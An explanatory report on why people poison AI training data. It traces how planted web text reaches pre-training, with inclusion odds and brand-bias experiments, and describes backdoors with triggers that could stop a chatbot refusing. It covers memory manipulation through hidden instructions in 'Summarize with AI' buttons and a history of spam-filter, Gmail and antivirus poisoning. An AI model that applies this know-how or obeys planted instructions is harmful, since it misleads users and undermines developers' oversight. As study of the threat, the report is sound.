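# Economic motives for poisoning AI training data, and how they change over time

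## What is data poisoning, and what could anyone gain from it?

Data poisoning means deliberately planting or altering training data, the text, images or code from which an AI model learns, to change how the model behaves. The attacker does not have to break into the developer's computers, because a chatbot's model learns mostly from text on the public web, and anyone who can publish there has some chance, usually a small one, of adding to what it learns. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the first such attacks to 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms.

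Researchers define poisoning differently. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that some use the word only for tampering with data, while others also use it for tampering with the training procedure or giving the victim a finished model that contains a fault. They call the last of these model poisoning. It works only if the victim is willing to use the attacker's model, whereas poisoning the data may require only publishing a web page.

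### How a web page becomes part of an answer

A crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies them, may collect a motoring website's comparison of Citroën and Renault. Common Crawl, a public web archive, gathers pages this way, and AI companies also run their own crawlers. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists both Common Crawl and the company's crawler, ClaudeBot. The other sources are licensed collections, private third-party datasets, chats from users who allow it, text and images generated by AI models, and physical texts. The text alone exceeds 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) found in *Claude Opus 5*, its assessment of these disclosures, that they describe the data mostly at a high level. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a particular page was included, which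 hampers both poisoners and auditors.

An outsider has the most freedom at publication. The site's owner can write anything about the two cars, and a stranger can comment under the article.

Developers then filter the pages that crawlers collect. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order: software extracts the main text, identifies its language, applies quality rules and removes near-duplicates. These steps check form far more than accuracy. Zhang and colleagues collected the output of Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers deliberately faulty text and code. Human checkers found defects in 66.5% of the code documents they audited, yet 93.6% of the service's code passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. Passing a filter doesn't guarantee that a document reaches a training dataset. In Common Crawl, the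 team found 564 documents from three websites that run such tools, but they found only one page in FineWeb, a published pre-training dataset.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put odds on each step for a planted comment, using simulations so as not to disturb live websites. They scanned 181,857 pages that Common Crawl had already copied and found comments on 3.4% of them. They swapped real comments for invented ones and ran the pages through the filters behind Dolma 3, an open pre-training dataset. The planted text survived extraction 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of what remained survived the filters. The product is the inclusion probability, the chance that one planted item reaches the final training data:

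0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

The overall figure is small mainly because of the 3.4%. For a comment already on a page that accepts comments, the last two factors alone give about 4%. Both figures cover only pages that a crawler had already visited, and both would be lower for a developer with stricter filters than Dolma 3's.

The text that survives goes into pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model adjusts billions of internal numbers, its parameters, to get better at predicting the next token. The motoring page changes the parameters slightly, as does all the other text, but the model keeps no file containing the page. To test how large this effect could be, Graf and colleagues trained small models, of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text mixed with invented exchanges that favoured one company over a rival (Citroën over Renault,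 Boeing over Airbus, Pfizer over Moderna). They then compared the probability each model gave to a sentence favouring the chosen company with the probability it gave to the same sentence with the names swapped. At a poison rate (the share of the training data that the attacker controls) of 0.1%, the largest model favoured the chosen company in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a model trained on clean text.

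Developers then post-train the model, training it further on much smaller sets of good example answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better. This turns a text predictor into a helpful and safe assistant. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, post-training on clean examples cut the largest model's 19-point tilt to 2.6 points. Bigger models generally lost more of the effect than smaller ones, so a commercial model might keep very little of a planted brand preference. That extrapolation is uncertain because the models tested were small. Other kinds of poison are harder to remove. NIST cites research in which hidden behaviours in a pre-trained model persisted through both later fine-tuning and safety training.

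Attackers could also poison post-training data directly, since developers may gather examples and ratings from large numbers of people, any of whom could submit bad ones. These datasets are small, so each bad item has more influence, but an attacker has to be one of the contributors.

Finally, a user asks the chatbot which car to buy. It may answer from its parameters alone, or it may look up web pages as it answers, which is called retrieval. The motoring page can reach the chatbot through training or retrieval. OpenAI runs one crawler, GPTBot, for material that may be used in training and another, OAI-SearchBot, for ChatGPT's search results. A third program, ChatGPT-User, can open a page in response to a user's question. Website owners can block GPTBot and allow OAI-SearchBot. If they allow both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes.

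### Three aims

A poisoner may simply want to make a model worse. For example, someone might feed crawlers thousands of faulty programs, hoping that future models will write faulty programs for everyone. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) calls this indiscriminate poisoning.

Targeted poisoning changes a model's answers on one chosen subject without affecting its other answers. The invented exchanges about Citroën are an example. A model poisoned this way would write, translate and do arithmetic as well as before, so general quality tests would not detect the change.

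A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen phrase or pattern, called the trigger. Fendley and colleagues describe an early demonstration in which the attacker put stickers on stop signs in the training pictures so that the system would later misread stop signs with a sticker. Such a system reads signs without the sticker normally. In a chatbot, the trigger could be a phrase that makes it stop refusing dangerous requests.

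The aims can overlap. Graf and colleagues describe an attacker who makes a model answer with nonsense whenever certain phrases come up, so that users get no help on those topics. But the aims differ in how an attacker can gain from them. Biased answers take effect whenever ordinary customers ask ordinary questions, with no further action by the attacker. A backdoor does nothing until somebody supplies the trigger, so its owner needs a way to reach the finished product and then a cash-out, the step that turns a successful attack into money. General damage has no obvious cash-out unless the damaged model belongs to a rival.

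### Training, retrieval and memory

Newspapers and security companies also use "poisoning" for cases where nobody has touched the training data. Even a specialist study, Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026), written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, limits the term to the training phase in one chapter but elsewhere extends it to the stores of information that systems consult while in use. NIST distinguishes the two by whether the attacker controls part of the training data or the documents and web pages that a model reads as it runs.

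Planting pages for a chatbot to look up and repeat is therefore a separate practice, called retrieval manipulation. A newer technique, memory manipulation, targets the notes that some assistants keep about each user. Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. When a visitor clicks, the instructions tell the visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

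| | What changes | How long it lasts | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data poisoning | The model's parameters | Until further training removes it or the developer replaces the model | Everyone who uses the model, including through products that other firms build on it |
| Retrieval manipulation | A page or document the chatbot looks up | While the page stays up and the chatbot keeps finding it | People whose questions lead the chatbot to that page |
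| Memory manipulation | The assistant's notes on one user | Until someone deletes the note | That user |

The middle column matters most to anyone spending money. A planted page can start working as soon as a search system finds it, and stops working when the site's owner takes it down or the search system drops it. Poisoned training data takes effect only with the next model, but it can then remain in that model for as long as people use it. A saved note falls somewhere between the two. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Manipulating AI Summarization Features* (2026) points out that Microsoft 365 Copilot shows its memory as saved facts that persist from one session to the next.

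A strange answer from a chatbot rarely reveals its cause. One rough check is to ask the same question with web search and memory switched off. If the strange answer disappears, search or memory is the more likely cause. If it remains, the cause is in the model, though an honest mistake on the web is a much more common explanation than an attack. The same page can also appear in a chatbot's search results this month and in a new model's training data next year.

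### Why anyone would bother

Hershkovitz sorts poisoners by who they are: states, their contractors, insiders, corporate rivals, criminals, activists and lone hobbyists. This helps a security agency decide whom to watch, but it is less useful for predicting behaviour, because people of the same kind can act for different reasons. One insider may corrupt a dataset out of resentment, and another because a criminal gang has recruited them. Sorting by motive instead gives seven categories.

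- Amusement: someone wants to make a chatbot say something absurd, and the joke is the reward.
- Protest: someone objects to AI, or to the way companies build it, and wants to raise their costs or embarrass them.
- Protecting one's own work: a writer, artist or programmer wants companies to stop copying it or to pay for it.
- Profit: someone expects money from the changed behaviour, such as a seller whose product the chatbot now recommends, or a fraudster whose payments a bank's detection model now lets through.
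- Harming a competitor: a firm wants a rival's model to fail, or wants chatbots to speak badly of a rival's goods.
- Political influence: a government or movement wants its version of events to turn up in the answers.
- Personal grievance: a worker with access to the data wants to get back at an employer.

Real cases mix these motives. A planted sentence that praises Citroën's comfort at Renault's expense helps one firm and hurts the other, and the wording doesn't show which effect mattered more to the writer. A plausible motive also doesn't prove that anyone has acted on it. Hershkovitz states that criminal groups already offer data poisoning as a paid service, but names no group or sale. The same study elsewhere calls poisoning attacks on large language models in public use "largely theoretical".

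Artists who use Nightshade are the hardest case for this list. Computer scientists at the University of Chicago built this free tool, which alters the pixels of a picture so that it looks much the same to people but misleads a model that trains on it. In a statement quoted by MediaNama (2024), its makers argued that developers can ignore opt-out lists without consequence, and said the tool is meant to make training on unlicensed pictures more expensive. Ben Zhao, one of the makers, spoke on the university's podcast Big Brains of giving "a little bit of teeth to copyright". His colleague Shawn Shan told Keegan (2023) that the tool could give companies and artists an incentive to work together.

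The reasoning is like a price comparison. Suppose a licence for a set of pictures costs *L*, removing the poison from unlicensed copies costs *C*, and training on them uncleaned does damage worth *D*. A developer who copies without asking will either clean the pictures or accept the damage, whichever is cheaper, so the licence becomes the better buy once *L* is less than the smaller of *C* and *D*. The developer can also leave the pictures alone, which many artists would be happy with. One artist's pictures barely change *C* or *D*, so the pressure comes from large numbers of artists, and it also benefits those who never use the tool. The pressure weakens whenever cleaning gets cheaper, and Nightshade's makers cautioned that AI companies would find ways around the tool.

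So the motive is economic, and the method fits the definition of data poisoning, since the artist alters training data to change how a model behaves. Breen reports in *This Free Tool 'Poisons' AI Models* that some critics liken the tool to "illegal" hacking. But a hacker enters somebody else's system, while the artist posts an altered picture of their own, which does damage only when a developer copies it. The artist also earns nothing from the model's wrong answers. Any money would come from licensing work the artist already owns, so protecting one's own work should be listed as a separate motive from profit.

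An artist who poisons pictures to get paid for them has no more reason to do so once developers pay or leave the pictures out. This differs somewhat from protest, although the same person may have both motives, because someone who objects to AI as such would carry on regardless. Someone poisoning for profit would stop when the returns no longer covered the effort.

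## How did attacks on computer networks turn from mischief into business?

People attack computer networks for much the same reasons that people poison data, from amusement to profit, and they have been doing it for several decades longer. The usual account is mostly right that amateurs broke into systems for fun until the early 2000s, when criminals found ways to earn money from the same techniques. But some attackers wanted money from the start, and the pranks and protests never stopped.

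### Attacks for curiosity, protest and fame

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. *The Morris Worm*, a thirtieth-anniversary retrospective, estimates that it reached about 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet within 24 hours. Morris did not stand to make any money from it. According to *Case United States v. Morris* (2010), a summary of the appeal ruling, he wanted to show how weak network security was by exploiting flaws he had found. *The first Internet worm (1988)*, a University of St Andrews teaching page, similarly says that he meant no harm and was trying out what was possible. He still became the first person convicted under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, after a jury trial. The appeal judges held that prosecutors had to prove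 only that he meant to enter the computers without authorisation, not that he meant to do damage.

In August 1996 intruders replaced the US Justice Department's home page with a mocking version that attacked a new law against indecent material online. The e-mail viruses Melissa, in 1999, and ILOVEYOU, in 2000, mailed themselves to people in each victim's address book and clogged mail systems around the world, but neither carried a demand for money.

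Moore, Clayton and Anderson (2009), in *The Economics of Online Crime*, attribute much of the online nuisance before about 2004 to amateurs who defaced websites and wrote malicious software for "bragging rights". That motive limits the damage, because a defaced home page brings fame only if people notice it, and then the owner repairs it. The tenth defacement also impresses people less than the first. A thief with stolen card numbers, by contrast, makes more money with each extra victim and can keep making it for longer if nobody notices.

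### Hijacked computers and stolen cards

Spam gave attackers a market for hijacked computers. Mail providers shared blacklists of the internet addresses that sent spam and refused mail from them, so spammers began sending through other people's computers, which were not yet on any list. From about 2003 they could rent hijacked home computers in bulk. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) traces the large modern botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller, to this pressure from blacklists. A program that spread by itself had once brought its writer a reputation, and now it could also earn money by collecting computers that others would pay to use.

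In *The Hackers are Coming!* (2005), an essay on his blog, Schneier on Security, the security specialist Bruce Schneier argued that criminals had become the main source of internet attacks. He expected them to use whatever worked, however crude, instead of looking for clever new attacks as hobbyists did. He also expected them to hide their attacks rather than advertise them, and to be more likely than hobbyists to pick particular targets and risk prison.

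Schneier's evidence came from his company, Counterpane, which monitored more than 500 networks. Between January and October 2005, financial firms accounted for half of the targeted scans it recorded and 18% of all security events, second to technology firms at 26%. These figures fit his argument but do not establish it, because they cover a single ten-month period and so can't show a change over time, and because a company with many banks among its customers will record many attacks on banks. He also reported a decline in the "noisy" scanning that hobbyists favoured, but gave no numbers.

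Better evidence came from the criminals' own advertisements. For *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Internet Miscreants*, Franklin, Paxson and colleagues (2007) logged public chat channels where thieves traded with one another. The log covers January to August 2006 and contains over 13 million messages from more than 100,000 nicknames. Sellers offered stolen card numbers, bank logins, hijacked computers and lists of e-mail addresses. The team labelled 3,789 randomly chosen lines by hand and trained software on most of them to sort the rest. The software was right 68% of the time when it marked a message as an advertisement for hijacked computers, and it found only 43% of such advertisements.

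Many of the traders had card numbers or bank logins but no way to turn them into money. They went to a "cashier", who specialised in emptying stolen accounts. A cashier might in turn hire a "confirmer" to impersonate the account's owner when a money-transfer company asked questions. Cashiers placed more advertisements than any other kind of service provider. The helpers usually took their fees through e-gold, an online currency, or by Western Union transfer.

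None of these people could take a cheat to court, so the channels' administrators gave a mark of trust to sellers who had posted working samples. This is one reason so many card numbers were posted publicly for free. Franklin and colleagues suspected that the administrators were cheating too, by collecting card numbers for themselves. One automated command was supposed to look up a card's credit limit, but the program behind it just calculated an answer from the card's digits. Users typed 25,696 different card numbers into it, about a quarter of all those in the log.

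The team proposed using this distrust to undermine the market, since shutting down a channel often just moved the trade to a new one. Investigators could earn the mark of trust under many false names, then take buyers' money and deliver nothing, until buyers would no longer pay any seller a good price.

The log is much weaker evidence of how much the trade earned. Franklin and colleagues found 87,143 card numbers that passed a basic validity check. They multiplied that by $427.50, the median loss in card fraud cases reported to a US complaints centre, to get just over $37 million. Adding the balances of the advertised bank accounts brought the total to $93 million. Both figures assume that every card and account was real and that thieves took all the money. The balances also include $15.9 million in mortgages, which are normally debts rather than money that could be stolen. The team said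 the figures probably overstate what the posted data was worth, but that sellers may have held back many more cards than they showed. A Schneier on Security post about the study called the data "extremely noisy".

### What made crime pay

The Morris worm reached universities that had little a stranger could sell. By 2006 millions of people banked and shopped online, and a thief on another continent could reach their money with a short string of digits or a password. According to SecurityWeek's *Understanding the Evolution of Cybercrime to Predict its Future*, which reports on a study by the security company HP Wolf Security, people realised during the dotcom boom that there was money to be made online.

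Attackers also needed a way to collect money from their victims. Services such as e-gold and Western Union let strangers pay one another across borders. Sellers of spam-advertised goods didn't need these services to collect from customers, because an online shop could take ordinary credit cards.

Online criminals also began to specialise. Moore and colleagues compare online crime with the pin factory described by the eighteenth-century economist Adam Smith, where workers made far more pins by each doing one step than by each making whole pins. A person who was good at stealing card numbers could now leave the cashing to others, who did not have to know anything about computers.

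Specialists who compete for customers also cut their prices. SecurityWeek reports that Zeus, a program for stealing bank details, first sold for $8,000. Competition from a cheaper rival, SpyEye, brought the price down to about $500, and in 2011 someone leaked the code, which made it free. HP's researchers found that 91% of the exploits (ready-made ways to use a software flaw) sold in criminal markets cost less than $10, while custom-made ones cost $1,000 to $4,000. Hijacked computers also became cheap. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) puts the price of a thousand at about $200 in Western countries and $5 to $10 in Asia.

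Weak defences helped turn attacks into a business. Schneier pointed out in his essay that when a criminal steals personal information from an organisation and uses it for identity theft, most of the cost falls on the people whose information was stolen, so the organisation has less reason to spend money on security. He saw the new data protection laws of the time, which penalised careless organisations, as a response to this.

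### What hundreds of millions of spam messages sold

Kanich and colleagues quote estimates that posting a thousand advertising letters cost between $250 and $1,000 at the time. Sending a thousand spam e-mails cost about 8 cents, so even a tiny number of sales might cover the cost, but nobody outside the business knew how many there were. Kanich and colleagues measured the number of sales by getting inside Storm, one of the large botnets.

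Storm's controllers sent their instructions through intermediary computers, which passed them to the hijacked machines that sent the spam. The researchers ran eight of these intermediaries and changed the links in some of the spam that passed through, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised site. They sent no spam of their own, and the recipients would have got the messages anyway. The copied pharmacy site worked like the original until the visitor clicked "Checkout", then showed an error page. The team counted each visitor who got that far as a sale.

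Over 26 days in the spring of 2008, the hijacked computers received orders to send 347.6 million pharmacy messages with altered links. Mail servers accepted about 82.7 million of them. The team counted 10,522 visits to the site and 28 attempts to buy:

28 ÷ 347,590,389 ≈ 0.00000008, or one sale for every 12.4 million messages.

All but one of the 28 wanted male-enhancement products. Their orders came to $2,731.88, or about $140 a day while the campaign was active. The researchers estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the botnet, so the whole pharmacy campaign would have brought in about $9,500 a day when active and roughly $3.5 million a year if it never paused. An IBM researcher had put the earnings from Storm's spam at "millions and millions of dollars every day".

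Spammers who advertised for online pharmacies typically kept about half of the sales, which in this case was under $1,400 of $2,731.88. At the market price of just under $80 per million messages, the mailing would have cost over $25,000, so anyone who hired Storm at that price would have lost nearly all of their money. Because the campaign kept running, Kanich and colleagues suspected that the botnet's operators were advertising the pharmacy themselves, at little cost beyond the wages of two or three good programmers. The choice of addresses supported this suspicion, because the pharmacy messages went to much the same mix as the messages that Storm used to infect new computers, which only its operators had reason to send.

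In 2008, criminals had not yet fully divided the work among specialists. They could buy most of what they needed, but at least one large spam operation seems to have made money only because the same people did several of the jobs. The team found this encouraging, since a business with thin margins and few people able to run it would be vulnerable to new defences.

These findings rest on 28 attempted purchases in one campaign, and chance alone could have made that number 20 or 40. The researchers could not confirm that the buyers would have completed their orders, and they strongly warned others against applying their rates elsewhere. The order of magnitude is the safest finding. About one recipient in ten million tried to buy something, which was apparently enough to sustain the business.

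### The weak point was the bank

Levchenko and colleagues collected almost a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the sites they led to, and identified shops selling medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software. Most of these shops belonged to 45 programs, which ran the websites, took the payments and paid the spammers a commission of 30% to 50%.

One order from the study involved at least six countries. A botnet sent the e-mail, which linked to a web address sold by a Russian registrar. A computer in China directed the buyer's browser to another in Brazil, which displayed the shop. The payment page came from Turkey, a bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and the pills arrived ten days later from Chennai in India.

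To find out which banks were involved, the team tried to buy something 120 times, using a new prepaid card for each order. The card issuer approved 76 of the payments, and its records named the bank at the other end. There were 13 banks in all. Weighted by the amount of spam each program sent, three banks handled over 95% of the goods. The researchers compared this with the other things a spammer needed:

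| What the seller needed | How concentrated the supply was | How easily the seller could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| A web address | One Russian registrar supplied almost 40% of those in the spam | Many cost under $1 in bulk, and there were roughly 900 accredited registrars |
| Web hosting | One Romanian company hosted just over 10% of the web servers | New hosting was available on demand, from about $30 a month |
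| A bank to take card payments | Three banks handled over 95% of the goods | A new account took days or weeks, with set-up fees and checks |

Shutting down web addresses and servers was a slow way to fight spam because spammers replaced them cheaply. Few banks, however, would knowingly take spammers as customers. The researchers kept placing orders for four months after the main study. Many of the programs switched banks in that time, but almost always to another bank already on the list, and only one new bank appeared.

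They proposed that US banks refuse to settle certain kinds of card payment with the banks on the list. Updating the list would take a few test purchases, while a spammer who lost a bank would need days or weeks to find another. US card issuers had already done something similar with online gambling. The team did not buy from every site, so the estimate assumes that each program used the same bank throughout. Their own orders supported this, with only two exceptions.

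Other researchers took up the idea, among them McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues in *Priceless* (2012). McCoy's later talk, *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (2016), described how it worked against sellers of counterfeit goods. An investigator buys something from the site, traces the account that receives the payment, and complains to Visa or MasterCard. The companies that handled payments for these sellers responded by building systems to recognise and reject test purchases while letting real customers through, and by sharing blacklists of suspected investigators. Attacking the payment step made the trade more expensive and the people in it more cautious, but didn't end the trade.

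Ransomware encrypts the victim's files, and the attacker demands money for the key. This almost entirely removes the need for buyers, cashiers or shops to turn stolen data into money, because the victim pays the attacker directly, and will often pay a great deal for files that are worthless to anyone else. In 1989, a year after the Morris worm, somebody posted thousands of floppy disks, supposedly containing information about AIDS, that scrambled the file names on a victim's computer and demanded payment to a post office box in Panama. Ransomware became a large business only after the spread of cryptocurrency in the 2010s let victims pay a stranger abroad without going through a bank.

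### Did motives change, or the mix of attackers?

Some attackers sought profit even during the amateur years, as the 1989 disks show. Earlier, from the 1960s, some people tricked telephone networks into giving them free long-distance calls, and some of them sold the equipment to others. An undated lecture slide on Columbia University's website, *Hacking for Profit*, lists a seller whose web prices someone had changed, an internet provider hacked by a competitor, and at least two customers who were flooded with data packets while paying for each packet they received. The slide has no names or amounts, so these cases prove only that a teacher of computer security knew of such attacks. Even ILOVEYOU tried to install a program that collected passwords, at a time when many people paid for internet access.

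Attacks without a profit motive continued after cybercrime became a business. In 2010 activists calling themselves Anonymous knocked payment companies' websites offline because the companies had cut off WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents. According to SecurityWeek, HP's researchers trace a line from Michelangelo, a 1991 virus that erased data, through Shamoon in 2012 to attacks on critical infrastructure in late 2021 and 2022, all of which destroyed data without demanding a ransom. Governments have also turned to crime for money. The researchers describe the North Korean group Lazarus as both a criminal gang and an arm of the state, because it steals to support a country under sanctions.

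The record also makes the early years look more innocent than they were. Thieves, unlike vandals, try to go unnoticed, so a defaced government website makes the news while a stolen customer list may never come to light. Later accounts may exaggerate organised crime online, since many of the people describing it worked for companies that sold protection against it. The UK Ministry of Defence requested *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) after sceptics complained that earlier studies had hyped the problem.

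This helps to explain why the dates differ. HP's researchers date the first phase, when prestige mattered more than money, from 1990 to 2006. Moore and colleagues put the start of serious online crime at about 2004, and Schneier thought criminals were already dominant in 2005. The market in the 2006 chat logs had its own administrators, specialists and scams, which must have taken some time to develop.

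Attacks on computer networks could have shifted from mischief to business in two ways. Individual hackers might have stopped working for fame and started working for money, or they might have carried on as before while a much larger number of thieves joined them. Suppose vandals carry out 100 attacks a year, and ten years later they still carry out 100 while newcomers carry out 900 for money. Vandalism has fallen from all attacks to a tenth of them, although no vandal has changed motive.

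Anderson and colleagues' classification of online crime lends some support to the second explanation. They separate traditional crimes that now happen online, such as tax and welfare fraud, from crimes whose methods have changed. People who cheat on their taxes through a website were never hackers seeking fame. The cashiers in the chat channels needed to know more about banks and money transfers than about computers, and SecurityWeek describes many small-time criminals with no technical skills who buy ready-made kits. These people came to networks because they could make money there and others had made the tools easy to use.

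Some individuals did move from mischief to business. Alex Holland, who wrote HP's study, told SecurityWeek that many people come to online crime from breaking the protections on video games, after discovering that criminals will pay for the same skills. We don't know how many took this route, because nobody followed a group of early hackers through their careers. The chat logs can't be used to count them either, because the same person may have come back many times under different names. Most of the nicknames that Franklin and colleagues recorded were active for less than 40 minutes, and a quarter of them posted a single message.

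## Did anyone poison learning systems for money before chatbots?

Spammers tried to mislead learning systems for money years before the public had chatbots, and Google saw groups of them do this to Gmail. Someone also poisoned the data behind several antivirus products, but nobody has proved who did it or why. Sellers also bought fake reviews and links, though most of these purchases exploited a ranking formula and didn't change a trained model.

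### Filters that learned from people's mail

The pharmacy spammers whose sales Kanich and colleagues counted could earn nothing from a message that a filter hid. From about 2002 many filters learned from examples. Someone, often the owner of the inbox, marks past messages as spam or legitimate, and the filter counts how often each word appears in each group. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, explained in 2008 how SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads, turned these counts into a score for each word:

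score = share of spam containing the word ÷ (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

A word that appears only in spam scores 1, and a word that appears only in legitimate mail scores 0. The filter adjusts the scores of rare words, then combines up to 150 of the most informative scores in a message to classify it as spam, legitimate or unsure.

Spammers often padded their messages with innocent words so that filters would be less likely to flag them. Padding alone is evasion, because it doesn't change the filter. It becomes poisoning when the filter trains on the padded message and starts to link the innocent words with spam.

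Makers of spam filters disagreed about whether such poisoning worked. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) noticed that their opinions matched their products. Process Software and the programmer Paul Graham, whose filters learned word by word, claimed that it didn't work, while Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, claimed that it did. Graham-Cumming then tried a new attack on a filter that retrained itself on every message. He sent it extra spam messages, each containing one made-up word, to dilute the evidence against real spam words. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 ordinary spam messages past the filter. At the bulk price that Kanich and colleagues later reported, the attacker would have spent about $27 to put 101 advertisements in a single inbox, far too few to expect a sale.

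Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". Much of the difficulty was that each person trained a separate filter. An attacker had to poison these filters one at a time, and, as Graham had pointed out, the words that mark a message as innocent, such as friends' names or job jargon, differ from person to person.

Nelson and colleagues considered an attacker who instead wants the filter to block legitimate mail. This attacker sends messages full of ordinary words. Recipients correctly mark them as spam, which raises the spam scores of those words. Once enough real mail has landed in the spam folder, people switch the filter off and see the advertisements again. A company bidding for a contract could use a narrower version of this attack to keep a rival's bid from reaching the customer.

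A made-up example shows how a few messages can have a large effect. Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "plumbing" appears in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. The word's score is 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.01), or about 0.09, which counts strongly in a message's favour. After the filter learns from 101 attack messages containing the word, it appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to about 0.68. Most messages contain many uncommon words like this, and the attacker can raise all their scores at once.

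In the team's main test, SpamBayes learned from 10,000 messages, half of them spam. With 101 attack messages added, about 1% of the total, the filter misfiled 36% of legitimate mail. Each attack message contained 90,000 words that were common in online discussion groups. Since 204 of these messages held 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, the 101 must have supplied roughly three-quarters of the text. The 1% is a share of messages, so it is a poor guide to how much text an attacker has to control.

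The team tested the narrower attack on 20 legitimate messages, sending 300 attack messages aimed at each. An attacker who could guess only 30% of the words in a target message changed how the filter classified 12 of the 20 (60%).

Their best defence tested each new message before training on it and discarded any that would make the filter worse at sorting known mail. It caught every word-stuffed message and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not detect attacks on a single future message, because these do not noticeably affect how the filter sorts known mail. Justin Mason suggested on SpamBayes's mailing list that adopting the defence "might be worthwhile", and Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that careful training by hand already achieved something like it.

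### Laboratory attacks, 2006 to 2010

In *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli count the SpamBayes study among the earliest poisoning attacks, which they date to between 2006 and 2010. Most of the others targeted software that learned to recognise worms or unusual network traffic. James Newsome and colleagues misled a worm detector by adding the same feature to every worm in its training data. The detector learned to require that feature, so later worms without it got through. Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok made a different detector block harmless traffic. Their attacking computer behaved as if it were infected, then sent requests that resembled ordinary visits to one chosen service, and the detector learned to block such visits.

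Theorists had worked on the problem earlier still. According to Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved in 1993 that, in a standard mathematical model of learning, an attacker with full control over a share β of the training examples can in general stop a learner from getting its error rate down to ε if

β ≥ ε ÷ (1 + ε).

To cause an error rate of 1%, the attacker needs just under 1% of the examples. This assumes the worst case, in which the attacker can write any example and give it any label, so real attackers may well need more.

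Barreno and colleagues imagined an unscrupulous merchant who gets a security system to block customers on their way to a competitor's web shop. Neither they nor the other researchers of these years described a real merchant doing this. Their experiments showed that the methods worked on the systems they tested, but not whether anyone would find them worth the trouble.

### Gmail and the "not spam" button

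A shared spam filter is a better target than a personal one because a single change affects everybody's inbox. Gmail's filter learns partly from users marking messages as "spam" or "not spam". Bursztein (2018) reported in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge amounts of their own spam as "not spam". Google counted at least four such large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

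This is the clearest case of poisoning for money before chatbots. Spammers fed false labels to a trained model, and the company that ran the model described the attack. Bursztein gave no figure for the extra spam that got through, so we know that professional spammers thought the attempt worthwhile, but not whether it made them money.

Bursztein advised others who run such systems to limit how many examples any one user or small group can contribute. He also advised them to compare each newly trained filter with the previous one, and to require it to pass a test on a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages, before relying on it. Under contribution limits, a spammer needs more accounts, which cost money. Bursztein attributed much of the black-market trade in accounts and internet addresses to websites' limits on each user.

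### False samples for antivirus companies

Antivirus programs recognise harmful software partly by signatures, patterns that identify a file as malicious. New malware appears so fast that antivirus companies generate many signatures automatically. The samples they use come from customers, rival companies and VirusTotal, a website where anyone can submit a suspicious file to many antivirus products at once. VirusTotal shows how each product classified the file and shares the data with the companies.

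On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus program began to flag the installer for a Brother printer, an Epson program and a small utility as malware. The mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft corrected it within eight hours. Jia and Batchelder, who both worked at Microsoft, found that someone had sent the company hundreds of doctored clean files on 6 March (*Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, 2013). The files contained fragments of the detection patterns that Microsoft and other companies used. Microsoft's system misclassified them as disguised malware and generated a signature that matched their clean parts, so it also flagged the genuine programs.

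*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, Batchelder and Jia's (2013) slides for the same conference, describes a second wave. About 2,000 junk files arrived starting on 29 April, apparently to find weaknesses in the signatures themselves, and the wave was still going on in October. Two doctored files ended up in the collection that AV-Test, an independent laboratory, used to rate antivirus products that August, so a company could have improved its rating by flagging junk.

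Microsoft responded by screening for doctored files and making one type of signature match only exact copies of a file. It also wanted companies that shared samples to say where the samples came from. Batchelder later told Reuters that he had asked his staff not to look for the culprit, because the weakness was the whole industry's reliance on trust.

In August 2015 Reuters reported that two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab, an antivirus company in Moscow, had accused it of tricking competitors' products into flagging harmless files as malicious, on and off, for more than ten years. iTnews also ran the story, as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*. The former employees said that the targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast, and that Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, had ordered some of the attacks, partly to gain market share and partly to punish smaller rivals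 for copying his detections.

Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusation "meritless and simply false". Eugene Kaspersky (2015), in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, added that the company had itself been a victim. In November 2012 its products wrongly flagged the gaming program Steam and two other popular programs, because someone had been submitting slightly altered copies of them for months. The false alarms began only when the programs' owners released updates that resembled the altered copies. In 2013 the affected companies met in private and discussed whether another antivirus company or a malware writer trying to escape detection might be responsible, but they reached no conclusion.

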